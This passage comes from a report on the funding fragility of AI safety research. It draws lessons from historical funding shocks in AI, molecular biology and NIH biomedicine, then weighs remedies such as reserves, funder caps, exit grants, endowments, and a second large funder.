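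The Edinburgh department's leaders were also in such serious conflict that the university considered moving one research group to a separate department, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). A funder that already doubted the field could treat these disputes as another reason to spend less. The report gave the SRC a justification for cuts, but it probably wasn't their only cause.

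Researchers were divided over the Lighthill report. Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too quickly. Eleven American researchers wrote to the SRC's chairman about the report in 1973. But Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the published comments, largely agreed with Lighthill.

In 1982 Lighthill, defending his own report, claimed that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to reorganise that work. But that same year Needham and a colleague advised the SRC's successor, recommending a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983, about ten years after the report, with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million including industry's share. It returned largely because Japan had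 announced an ambitious computing programme.

Some researchers left Britain rather than wait for funding to recover. Geoffrey Hinton, who began a PhD at Edinburgh in 1972 and later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States. Other countries got most of the benefit of the training Britain had paid for.

AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon depended mainly on the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. In 1969 Congress required military research to relate directly to a military purpose. DARPA then moved away from open-ended grants towards projects with specific goals, and in the mid-1970s it chose not to continue a five-year programme on speech recognition.

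In *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh disputes that these cuts caused a general collapse and argues that the American AI community kept growing through the 1970s. Other agencies paid for some of the work. From 1973, for example, NIH funded a shared computer at Stanford for AI research in medicine. Researchers who wanted to build general-purpose robots had fewer possible funders than those who could present their work as medicine.

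The second loss followed a boom in the 1980s, when companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that applied rules to imitate specialists, and on specialised computers to run them. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, spent about $1 billion over a decade on AI and related technology. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers collapsed because cheaper ordinary machines had become good enough. At about the same time, DARPA's new head of computing, who was sceptical of AI, cut the agency's funding for it.

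AI researchers therefore lost commercial and government funding within a few years of each other. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from more than 5,000 in the mid-1980s to about 2,000 in 1991. A researcher whose grant ended in 1975 might have found work at a growing company, but this was much harder later, when companies were failing too.

AI research continued, but many researchers called it machine learning, robotics or informatics, partly because "AI" had become a bad label for a grant application. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained about the "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when people were using it every day. Counting only the projects called AI would therefore have overestimated the damage to the field. But a new name could also reflect a shift in research, since practical applications were easier to fund than attempts to build general intelligence.

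### How governments took over molecular biology

Molecular biology is the most encouraging case. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation made the mathematician Warren Weaver head of its natural sciences programme. Weaver wanted to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to living things, and he called this work "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938. The American government gave university biologists little money at the time, so Rockefeller was probably the most important funder of this kind of research.

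In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Lily Kay (1993) estimates that the Rockefeller Foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States from 1932 to 1959, or less than $1 million a year. The money paid for fellowships, salaries and expensive equipment. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for discoveries about genes had received support from the foundation, often many years earlier.

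In *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982), Pnina Abir-Am argued against the view that Weaver created the field. She thought that the foundation mainly spread physical techniques and missed or misunderstood some of the most original biological ideas. Other historians found this too harsh. The dispute is hard to settle because a foundation that supports many of the best scientists will share the credit for their success even if they would have succeeded without it. The funding clearly helped, but this case doesn't prove that one dominant funder can plan a new science.

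Max Perutz's career shows how the change of funders worked for one researcher. Perutz, an Austrian refugee at Cambridge, wanted to find the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Rockefeller began paying for his post in 1939. In 1945 he got a fellowship from Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, and in 1947 the government's Medical Research Council set up a small unit for him and one colleague, John Kendrew. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 1962. Perutz had needed more than 20 years and at least three funders, none of which had required a finished structure before the next took over.

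Governments were greatly increasing their research funding at the same time. NIH's budget rose from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966. Rockefeller moved much of its scientific funding into agriculture in the 1950s, but this didn't cause a crisis because most American biologists could already apply for public money.

The governments funded molecular biology because they expected practical results, not to rescue Rockefeller's grantees. The Second World War had convinced politicians that research could quickly produce useful things, such as mass-produced penicillin, and voters wanted treatments for cancer and heart disease. Molecular biologists could reasonably present their work as part of that effort. Private funders were still needed after public funding arrived. Picower, for example, gave grants for research that NIH considered too preliminary.

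### The doubling of American health research

A funder can cause problems by growing too quickly, even if it never makes a large cut. Congress doubled NIH's budget from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Growth then almost stopped while inflation continued, and by 2013 the budget's purchasing power was more than a fifth below its 2003 level.

NIH still had far more money than before the doubling, and the trouble that followed came partly from the way multi-year grants work. Suppose a funder pays each grant in four equal yearly instalments, and its budget has been growing by 15% a year, which doubles it in five years. When the budget reaches $100 million, about $70 million goes to grants from earlier years and $30 million to new ones. If the budget then stays at $100 million, continuing grants will need $80 million the next year, because the grants that end date from when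 the budget was smaller. That leaves $20 million for new grants, a third less than the year before.

The actual fall in NIH's new grants was smaller than this. NIH made about 10,400 new and renewed awards for research projects in 2003 and about 9,100 in 2006. But applications rose from about 35,000 to about 46,000 over the same three years, so the success rate fell from 30% to 20%. Most of that drop came from the rise in applications, since the rate would have fallen only to 26% if applications had stayed at 35,000.

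Universities had built laboratories and hired scientists during the doubling, often expecting future grants to pay many of the salaries. Those scientists began applying for their own grants just as funding stopped growing. Applicants responded to the lower odds by applying more often, which lowered the odds further. Graduate programmes couldn't adjust quickly, since a student who started in 2002 might finish in 2008 and look for a permanent job several years after that.

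In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen used this experience to warn against repeating it in other sciences. They argued for slower, steadier growth, because a research system takes years to train people and can't easily reverse the process. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Bruce Alberts and three other prominent biologists attributed the field's problems to a long-standing assumption that it would always grow quickly. They thought the resulting competition discouraged good students and original work.

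The doubling still had large benefits. NIH funded many more projects than it otherwise could have, and some of the scientists drawn in by the doubling did excellent work. Competition for jobs had also been getting worse before 1998. The end of the doubling was easier to predict than most funding shocks, because its supporters had presented it as a five-year plan from the start. Universities expanded anyway, since each could gain by hiring before its rivals did. In 2009 Congress gave NIH another $10.4 billion in economic stimulus funds to spend over about two years, and success rates fell again when the funds ran out.

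Charities and drug companies increased some of their research spending, but they were too small or had different aims, so nobody replaced the missing growth in NIH's budget. Congress began raising that budget substantially again in 2016, and NIH's purchasing power took roughly two decades to return to near its 2003 level.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Main funder's share | Notice | Replacement | Main losses | Recovery |
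|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2021 | About a third on average, but nearly 60% in 2021 | Nearly three years | Carnegie, Longview and partners, in part | Some newcomers left | Probably incomplete after five years |
| Picower and JEHT grantees, 2008 | Varied, such as a quarter of one law firm's support | None | Emergency grants, then new foundations | Risky research and some justice projects | From months to several years |
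| AI, 1970s | SRC and DARPA were the main funders | Some warning | Other agencies, companies and later programmes | General-purpose robotics, and researchers who moved abroad | About ten years in Britain |
| AI, late 1980s | DARPA was the main public funder in the US | Little | Other fields and applications | Jobs and work on general intelligence | From six years to more than a decade |
| Molecular biology, 1940s–50s | Rockefeller was probably the largest | Gradual change | Governments | Few obvious losses | No clear gap |
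| US biomedicine, 2003 | NIH was the main public funder | Five-year plan | None until Congress raised the budget | Young scientists' chances of a grant or job | About 20 years |

In most of these cases the field survived, and the organisations with other income did best. The MIT institute could withstand losing Picower's funding because NIH paid for much of its work, and Tierney's arms control group could withstand losing MacArthur's because it had never relied on it too heavily. Newcomers and unusual projects were more vulnerable. New funders usually chose what they wanted to support instead of copying the old funder's list, so a field's total funding could recover without the same work being funded again.

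Advance notice helped, but the amount of money available from other funders seems to matter at least as much as the length of the notice. MacArthur's grantees had nearly three years to look for money, yet only about half of the established groups found any. Molecular biologists had an easier time because another funder was already growing.

AI safety is much larger than the two philanthropic fields that suddenly needed replacement money. A donor could have replaced MacArthur's nuclear grants with $15 million a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than 20 times that amount to AI safety. Few foundations could replace funding on that scale, so the partial recovery in nuclear security may be too optimistic a guide for AI safety. By contrast, American biomedicine's main funder, NIH, had a budget in 2003 about 27 times the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in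 2026. No private donor could have made up for the slower growth of NIH's budget.

The biomedical case is still a useful warning about rapid growth. NIH took five years to double its budget, while Coefficient's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 alone and may nearly triple in 2026. AI safety groups are hiring and training people during this growth, much as universities did. If commitments merely levelled off, many new researchers could compete for a fairly constant amount of money. But Coefficient often commits several years of funding at once, so its grantees may have more time to adjust than the NIH example suggests.

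An organisation's age also matters. Harvard, MIT and the main nuclear policy groups had existed for decades, with permanent staff, known results and donors who remembered them. Many AI safety organisations are less than ten years old and have never had to survive a bad year for funding. But young organisations may change direction more easily. MacArthur's evaluators criticised the nuclear field because the same people had led it for decades and newcomers struggled to enter it.

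Technical AI safety researchers also have better-paid alternatives outside their field than almost anyone in these cases, at least while AI companies are doing well. Harvard's professors kept their jobs when Picower closed, and biologists who left universities could often work for drug companies. Nuclear policy experts could sometimes move into government, but few companies wanted to pay them to argue for fewer weapons. In the late 1980s, AI researchers lost grants and commercial jobs together, so that period is a better guide to what might happen if AI companies lost much of their value. But the companies are far larger and more useful now, so a fall in their share prices wouldn't necessarily stop them from hiring.

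Public demand may be the most important difference. Molecular biology could lead to new medicines, which made it attractive to governments of almost any party. Nuclear security work aims to prevent war, but voters can't see which grants helped. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the danger much more visible, but MacArthur still left the field, and not enough new money came in to make up for its exit. AI safety falls somewhere between the two. Governments and companies will pay for tests and security tools they can use themselves, but research on a danger that may be years away, or criticism of the companies, is more likely to depend on philanthropists.

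## Ways to make the field less fragile

In other fields, the organisations that coped best with losing a main funder were usually those with other income. AI safety groups can also look for other income and save money. Funders can make a shock less sudden, but the field will stay dependent on Coefficient Giving unless other large funders grow.

### Savings

Suppose a research group spends $3 million a year, or $250,000 a month, and has six months of reserves ($1.5 million) when it loses its main funder. If that funder supplied 70% of the budget, the group is short by $175,000 a month and its reserves fill the gap for about 8.6 months. If the funder supplied 30%, the gap is $75,000 a month and the reserves last 20 months. The general rule is

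months of cover = months of reserves / share of funding lost

Twenty months is long enough to apply to almost any funder, including slow public programmes. With 8.6 months, the managers might complete one or two rounds of applications before they had to warn staff that their jobs were at risk. Cutting spending by 20% immediately would extend the 8.6 months to 12.

All this assumes that the other funders keep paying. If the main funder disappears in a crash that also halves everyone else's giving, the group with the 70% funder loses 85% of its income and runs out of money after 7.1 months. The group with the 30% funder loses 65% and runs out after 9.2 months. Its more varied funding gives it only two extra months in the crash, compared with 11 in an ordinary withdrawal. Cash reserves protect a group against a crash better than more donors who own AI shares.

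Reserves help with every kind of shock, although a bankrupt donor's estate might claim some of the money. Their main drawback is that they delay research. If AI safety nonprofits together spent $1 billion a year, six months of reserves would tie up $500 million, more than Coefficient committed to the field in 2025. People who expect transformative AI within a few years have good reason to dislike the delay. Donors may also choose groups that look needier over those with large reserves.

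Redwood Research lived on its savings in 2024, when it received almost no contributions. Lightcone Infrastructure, by contrast, had less than a month of runway at the end of 2025, even after a successful year of fundraising. The best evidence that reserves help is indirect. American health laboratories with a second grant kept their staff when a renewal came late, and savings should protect staff in much the same way.

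### Limits on one funder's share

A group can also cap the share of its budget that it takes from any one funder. If the cap is a fraction *c*, each dollar from other donors lets the group accept *c* / (1 − *c*) dollars from its main funder. That comes to $1 with a cap of 50% and 67 cents with a cap of 40%. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match and uses it to encourage other donors to give.

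A cap on Coefficient's share of a group's budget can make a funding shock worse. If the cap is 50% and a group at the cap loses $500,000 from another donor, it also has to turn down $500,000 from Coefficient. A group can avoid this by treating the cap as a target to meet over several years.

A cap limits the damage from losing the largest funder, but it slows growth and means spending more time raising money. Research on nonprofits in general doesn't clearly show that diversification improves their finances. The reserves example is a better argument for a cap, since reducing the largest funder's share from 70% to 30% more than doubles how long the same savings last if that funder leaves.

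### Earned income and gift agreements

Earned income helps when a donor's priorities change, because customers don't have to share those priorities. Lightcone's conference venue is the clearest success. But only the profit can pay for research. If a consulting contract brings in $500,000 and takes $400,000 of staff time, it replaces only $100,000 of grants. If the clients are AI companies, the contracts may disappear in the same crash as the donations. FAR.AI's cap on income from developers also limits this risk.

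A careful gift agreement mainly protects a grantee against a donor who changes their mind. The grantee can ask for general support, which it is free to save, and for several months' notice if the donor won't renew.

When a donor promises a fixed number of shares, the grantee bears the risk that their price will fall. The donor can take on that risk by promising a dollar amount, such as $10 million, payable in shares, and handing over more of them if the price falls. Many donors would refuse such terms, but the grantee can still limit its risk by selling the shares as soon as it receives them and waiting until then to hire anyone.

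No wording offers much protection if the donor goes bankrupt, because the estate might be able to cancel even a binding promise.

### Longer grants and planned exits

A multi-year grant protects against a late or refused renewal, but if the funder fails, only the money already paid is safe. Epoch AI, for example, has apparently received only the first instalment of its $68 million grant, so about $45 million is probably still unpaid. Paying the full grant at the start would remove that risk, but it would make it hard for the funder to withdraw support if the project went badly.

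Long grants also end, and a very large one is hard to replace. A funder could renew a two-year grant after its first year, so that the grantee always had at least a year left. The funder would then have to investigate the grantee every year instead of every two, and grantmakers are already short of time.

Exit grants are a cheap way for a funder that still has money to soften its departure. A final grant worth six months of the usual support gives the grantee six more months before its money runs out, whatever share of the budget the funder supplied. In the example with the 70% funder, the grant would cost $1.05 million and extend the grantee's runway from 8.6 months to 14.6. If Coefficient dropped grantees that together received 5% of a $1 billion yearly budget, giving them all six more months would cost $25 million. Grantees could plan for exit grants if funders published a promise to make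 them.

Giving grantees extra time to find new funding helps only if someone else is willing to pay. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees nearly three years, but only about half of the established groups found any new money. Exit grants also don't help when the funder has failed.

### Emergency money

A bridge fund supports groups that have lost one funder and are looking for another. For a group like the one above, with a 70% funder, replacing six months of that support costs $1.05 million, so 20 such groups would need $21 million in separate reserves. If no more than two of them lost their funder in the same year, a shared fund of $2.1 million would be enough. But if all 20 depended on Coefficient and it stopped paying, they would need the full $21 million. A bridge fund is therefore good value against unrelated funding losses, but not against the loss of Coefficient, which is the largest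 risk the field faces.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has volunteers who can recommend fast grants from their own budgets. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a similar system for a new platform. A "direct grantor" might give a project $10,000 immediately. In the next grant round, the first $10,000 that funders allocate to the project refills the grantor's budget, and the grantor can use it for another project. If nobody else wants to fund the project, the grantor loses the money.

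In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's Alexander Berger advises donors who have cash now to spend it faster, both to fill gaps before the AI fortunes become available and to help the field prepare for them. He acknowledges that forecasts of this money depend on the value of two potentially volatile companies. If the money comes late, the groups that have expanded will need rescuing, so spending faster now could make a later crash more damaging.

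### Matching

Coefficient invites donors who give over $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about its occasional one-to-one matches, and SFF also offers matching pledges. A match reduces a grantee's dependence on the matching funder if it brings in a new donor who keeps giving, but much less if the donor would have given anyway. No public figure seems to exist for how much new money Coefficient's matches have attracted.

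Lightcone Commons evaluators can consider a matching pledge, but only as ordinary evidence of how much good a grant would do. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that it would be odd for Coefficient's money to match money that Dustin Moskovitz gives through Lightcone. The grantee would formally have two funders but still depend largely on one fortune.

### Endowments

An endowment lets a group cover its costs from investment returns. At a payout of 5% a year, a group that spends $3 million a year needs a $60 million endowment. Covering $1 billion a year for the whole field would take $20 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away across all causes.

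Few donors are likely to want this. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the discussion with Berger, has found that rich people in Silicon Valley mostly don't want to create institutions that outlive them. Donors who expect rapid AI progress have even less reason to pay for research in 2080. A fund meant to run out after ten years could support the same group with only about $26 million, assuming it earned 3% a year after inflation. The group wouldn't have to seek renewals during that time, but it could also continue until the money ran out, even if its work stopped being useful sooner.

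Endowments also depend on markets. In a survey reported in The NonProfit Times' *Endowment, Foundation Leaders Nervous About Geopolitics, Liquidity* (2026), only 13% of endowment and foundation managers were very confident of reaching their three-year return targets, down from 19% in 2023.

A research group is safer with its own savings than with a foundation's endowment behind it, because the endowment helps grantees only if the foundation decides to spend more when they are in trouble. American foundations hold $1.8 trillion but are not meeting the needs of nonprofits in the current funding crisis, according to Smith Arrillaga's *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* (2026).

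### Selling AI shares early

Donors can protect future giving from a crash by selling some shares in advance. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in AI shares and wants to give $50 million a year for five years. Selling $250 million now, ignoring tax, secures all five years. If the remaining shares then fall by 80%, the donor has $400 million in total, compared with $200 million without the sale. If they double, the donor has $1.75 billion instead of $2 billion.

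That looks like a good trade, but early sellers have missed large gains so far. According to Pollard, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it listed. That is a more than 300-fold increase, though the gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares. A donor who sold everything in 2023 would have much less to give today. Selling enough to cover a few years of planned grants is easier to defend than selling everything.

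Anthropic's founders have hardly begun to diversify, having sold about 1.4% of their shares in the listing. Ordinary staff seem more cautious. Wealth advisers say that their clients at AI companies are diversifying and ask about a bubble in nearly every meeting, according to *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, 2026). Wealth planners quoted in *Charitable giving after Buffett* (Almazora, 2026) advise people enriched by Anthropic's listing to make sure of their liquidity before they plan a legacy. The advisers want to protect their clients, but diversification and liquidity would also make the clients' giving steadier.

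A donor-advised fund can help, because a donor can put in shares without paying capital gains tax, and the charity that runs the fund can sell them and keep the cash for later grants. Reich calls these funds "a scandal" because nothing obliges them to pay out and the organisations that hold them earn fees on the money that stays in them. He thinks donors who use them should commit to paying out 10–20% a year. Berger is less worried because he believes the average payout is already about 20%, but Reich objects that an average can hide accounts that pay out nothing for decades. A fund would make the field much safer if it held five years of planned grants in cash, but not if it were full of AI shares that nobody spends.

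One respondent to Chen's questions about a crash suggested that it might not matter much, because money could be far less useful to AI safety afterwards. That could well be right if AI progress had stalled, and donors then shouldn't give up much to insure against a crash. The argument is less convincing if share prices collapse while the technology keeps improving, because the field would still need its experienced staff as much as before.

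### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

Jack Lewars, the donor adviser who criticised the field's dependence on one funder, would rather have two organisations of Coefficient's size than one twice as large. He wants new donors to build more funders of that size, mainly by expanding existing mid-sized ones, and does not want Coefficient to shrink.

Based on Manifund's figures for 2026, if Coefficient doubled its $1 billion and other funders' giving stayed the same, it would supply 70% of the money and the field would have 2.0 effective funders. If a second organisation gave the extra $1 billion instead, it and Coefficient would each supply 35%, and there would be 3.8 effective funders. Losing either would still be very serious, but the other would be large enough to rescue many of the lost funder's grantees.

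The advantage of having two giant funders instead of one nearly disappears in a crash if both depend on AI shares. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of funders, the effective number of independent funders is 1.1 with one giant and 1.2 with two. Lewars's proposal would mainly protect against scandals, mistakes and changes of mind.

He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. Coefficient's AI safety commitments are on course to more than double in 2026, although his rule of thumb referred to an organisation's total giving.

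The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. The same is true of good projects, which is why applicants like having more funders. Suppose each funder independently has a 60% chance of approving a particular good project and a 5% chance of approving a particular harmful one.

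| Independent funders | Chance that someone funds the good project | Chance that someone funds the harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 54% |

On these invented but reasonable numbers, adding a second funder does a lot of good with little downside. Going from five funders to 15 does almost no good and more than doubles the danger. Real funders often share information and opinions, so both effects would be weaker.

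Lewars accepts that the curse is real but replies that the field would have fewer than 15 large funders, not hundreds, and that a single dominant funder can also make a harmful grant, with no equal to dissuade it. Judging by the table, even 15 could be too many if they ignored one another. His better reply is that funders can consult one another. If 15 funders agreed to support a risky project only when at least two of them approved, the chance of funding a harmful project would fall from 54% to 17%. But this rule would also block good projects that only one funder understood, and helping such projects is a large part of the case for having more funders.

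Lewars also concedes that two funders may investigate the same group separately, or each give it the full amount it needs. Sharing notes would save time, though it could spread one funder's mistake to the other.

Finding staff may be a harder problem. Only about 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). If a second Coefficient hired 20 of them, it would take a third to two-thirds of them, mostly from existing funders. Lewars would look outside the effective altruism movement, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Many of them can surely judge a budget or a manager, but few could judge a proposal for technical alignment research.

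New grantmakers will probably make worse grants at first, as Lewars admits. If a second organisation the size of Coefficient achieved 80% as much per dollar, the two together would achieve 10% less in a normal year than Coefficient would with twice the money, assuming it spent all of it equally well. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for halving the damage when one funder fails. The loss could be smaller, since a newcomer could begin with the good projects that Good Ventures turns down.

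Reich gives a reason to use existing organisations instead. In his experience, rich donors want to be effective, to spend their money in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but they can usually do only two of these. Giving through an organisation such as Coefficient lets them do all three. This is sensible advice for an engineer with $5 million to give. Lewars's argument applies mostly to donors who can afford to build something separate, such as a founder with billions or the OpenAI Foundation.

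Berger expects donors to give well under half of the new AI money on the advice of organisations like his, partly because about half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. The field's funding could therefore become less concentrated even if no donor sets out to build a second Coefficient.

### New money or new judgement?

Several smaller grantmakers already give applicants an alternative to Coefficient. A new grantmaker can make the field more resilient by bringing in money from another source or by having different people choose the grants.

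| Channel | New money? | New judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Probably most of it | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Probably most of it | Yes, from a tiny team |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No, mostly Tallinn's | Yes, from temporary evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | About a fifth of its planned first round | Yes, though some evaluators also work for other funders |
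| Manifund | Some | Yes, from many regrantors |

Longview and AISTOF do best on both counts. Coefficient refers donors to them and describes both as independent of it. Longview keeps many of its donors private, so outsiders can't check how much of its money is new. AISTOF had only about one full-time employee in mid-2026, and a fund this small can close because one person leaves, much as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed when its managers stepped back. According to UK AISI, AISTOF also contributes money to the Alignment Project, where other people choose the grants.

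Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures have set up a joint funding call without going through Coefficient. They promise applicants a first answer within four weeks and a decision within eight, and most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, according to Astralis Foundation. That is fast enough to help a group with a few months of funding left, but the whole call is worth only around $10 million.

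SFF's strength is how it combines evaluators' opinions. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A program then cycles through the evaluators, giving a little of each one's budget to that evaluator's best remaining choice. One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, which protects unusual projects. SFF has mostly added new judgement about how to spend money already in the field, although the Future of Life Institute also paid for part of a round in late 2023.

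Evaluators have little time to make that judgement. In the 2026 round, they were expected to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. One evaluator, who usually spends longer, still wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the process was "clearly breaking down".

Lightcone Commons tries to fix this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. It also tries to address donors' incentive to wait for each other. According to its website, each donor would like to give last, because if others fund the projects everyone likes, that donor has more left for personal favourites. The platform therefore splits the cost of shared projects in proportion to the donors' budgets. Suppose one donor has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first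 $100,000 two to one, and the smaller donor pays the other $50,000. If the larger donor leaves before the round ends, the software recalculates everyone's grants, and the smaller donor may pay the whole $150,000, leaving less for projects lower on its list.

The platform's planned first round had eight funders, but most of the money was to come from two of them. Tallinn and Moskovitz were to supply $15 million of the roughly $24 million, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $4 million. Only the remaining $5 million or so, from two anonymous donors and two named individuals, was likely to be new money. Tallinn's $10 million also depended on the other funders giving at least $10 million in total. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, they would have given only about $9 million, so his withdrawal could have cost the round $15 million.

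Donors can leave until they approve the final grants. They then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bans anyone who doesn't. The threat of a ban may deter careless donors but can't make a bankrupt donor pay. The platform and its evaluators charge donors 5% in total, or $1 million on a $20 million round. More sponsors may follow. Applicants to a new Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, are automatically entered in the main round too, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

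Manifund is small, but its public listings help other funders find projects, which a private application to one funder wouldn't do. For example, an Open Philanthropy employee learned from a post by Austin Chen that the research group Arb was raising money for an overview of AI safety in 2024. Arb had already raised about $10,000, and Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000.

A new funding channel may also add no money and no new decision-makers. Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn partly funded in 2023, made its fastest grants by letting SFF's volunteers use their existing SFF budgets, as Habryka explained at its launch. This gave applicants a quick and useful new way to reach those volunteers, who were still spending the same money.

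Shared funding channels can save donors a lot of trouble. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* asks most fundraisers to apply to funds instead of pitching to Anthropic staff directly, because people who work 60 to 80 hours a week would start to wonder which of their new friends wanted money. If everyone did this, fund managers would have more control over what gets supported.

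An easier application process can also attract far more applicants than funders can support. When Carnegie, Longview and their partners held their first joint call for nuclear security projects, they received nearly 500 applications and awarded 12 grants totaling $5.4 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).
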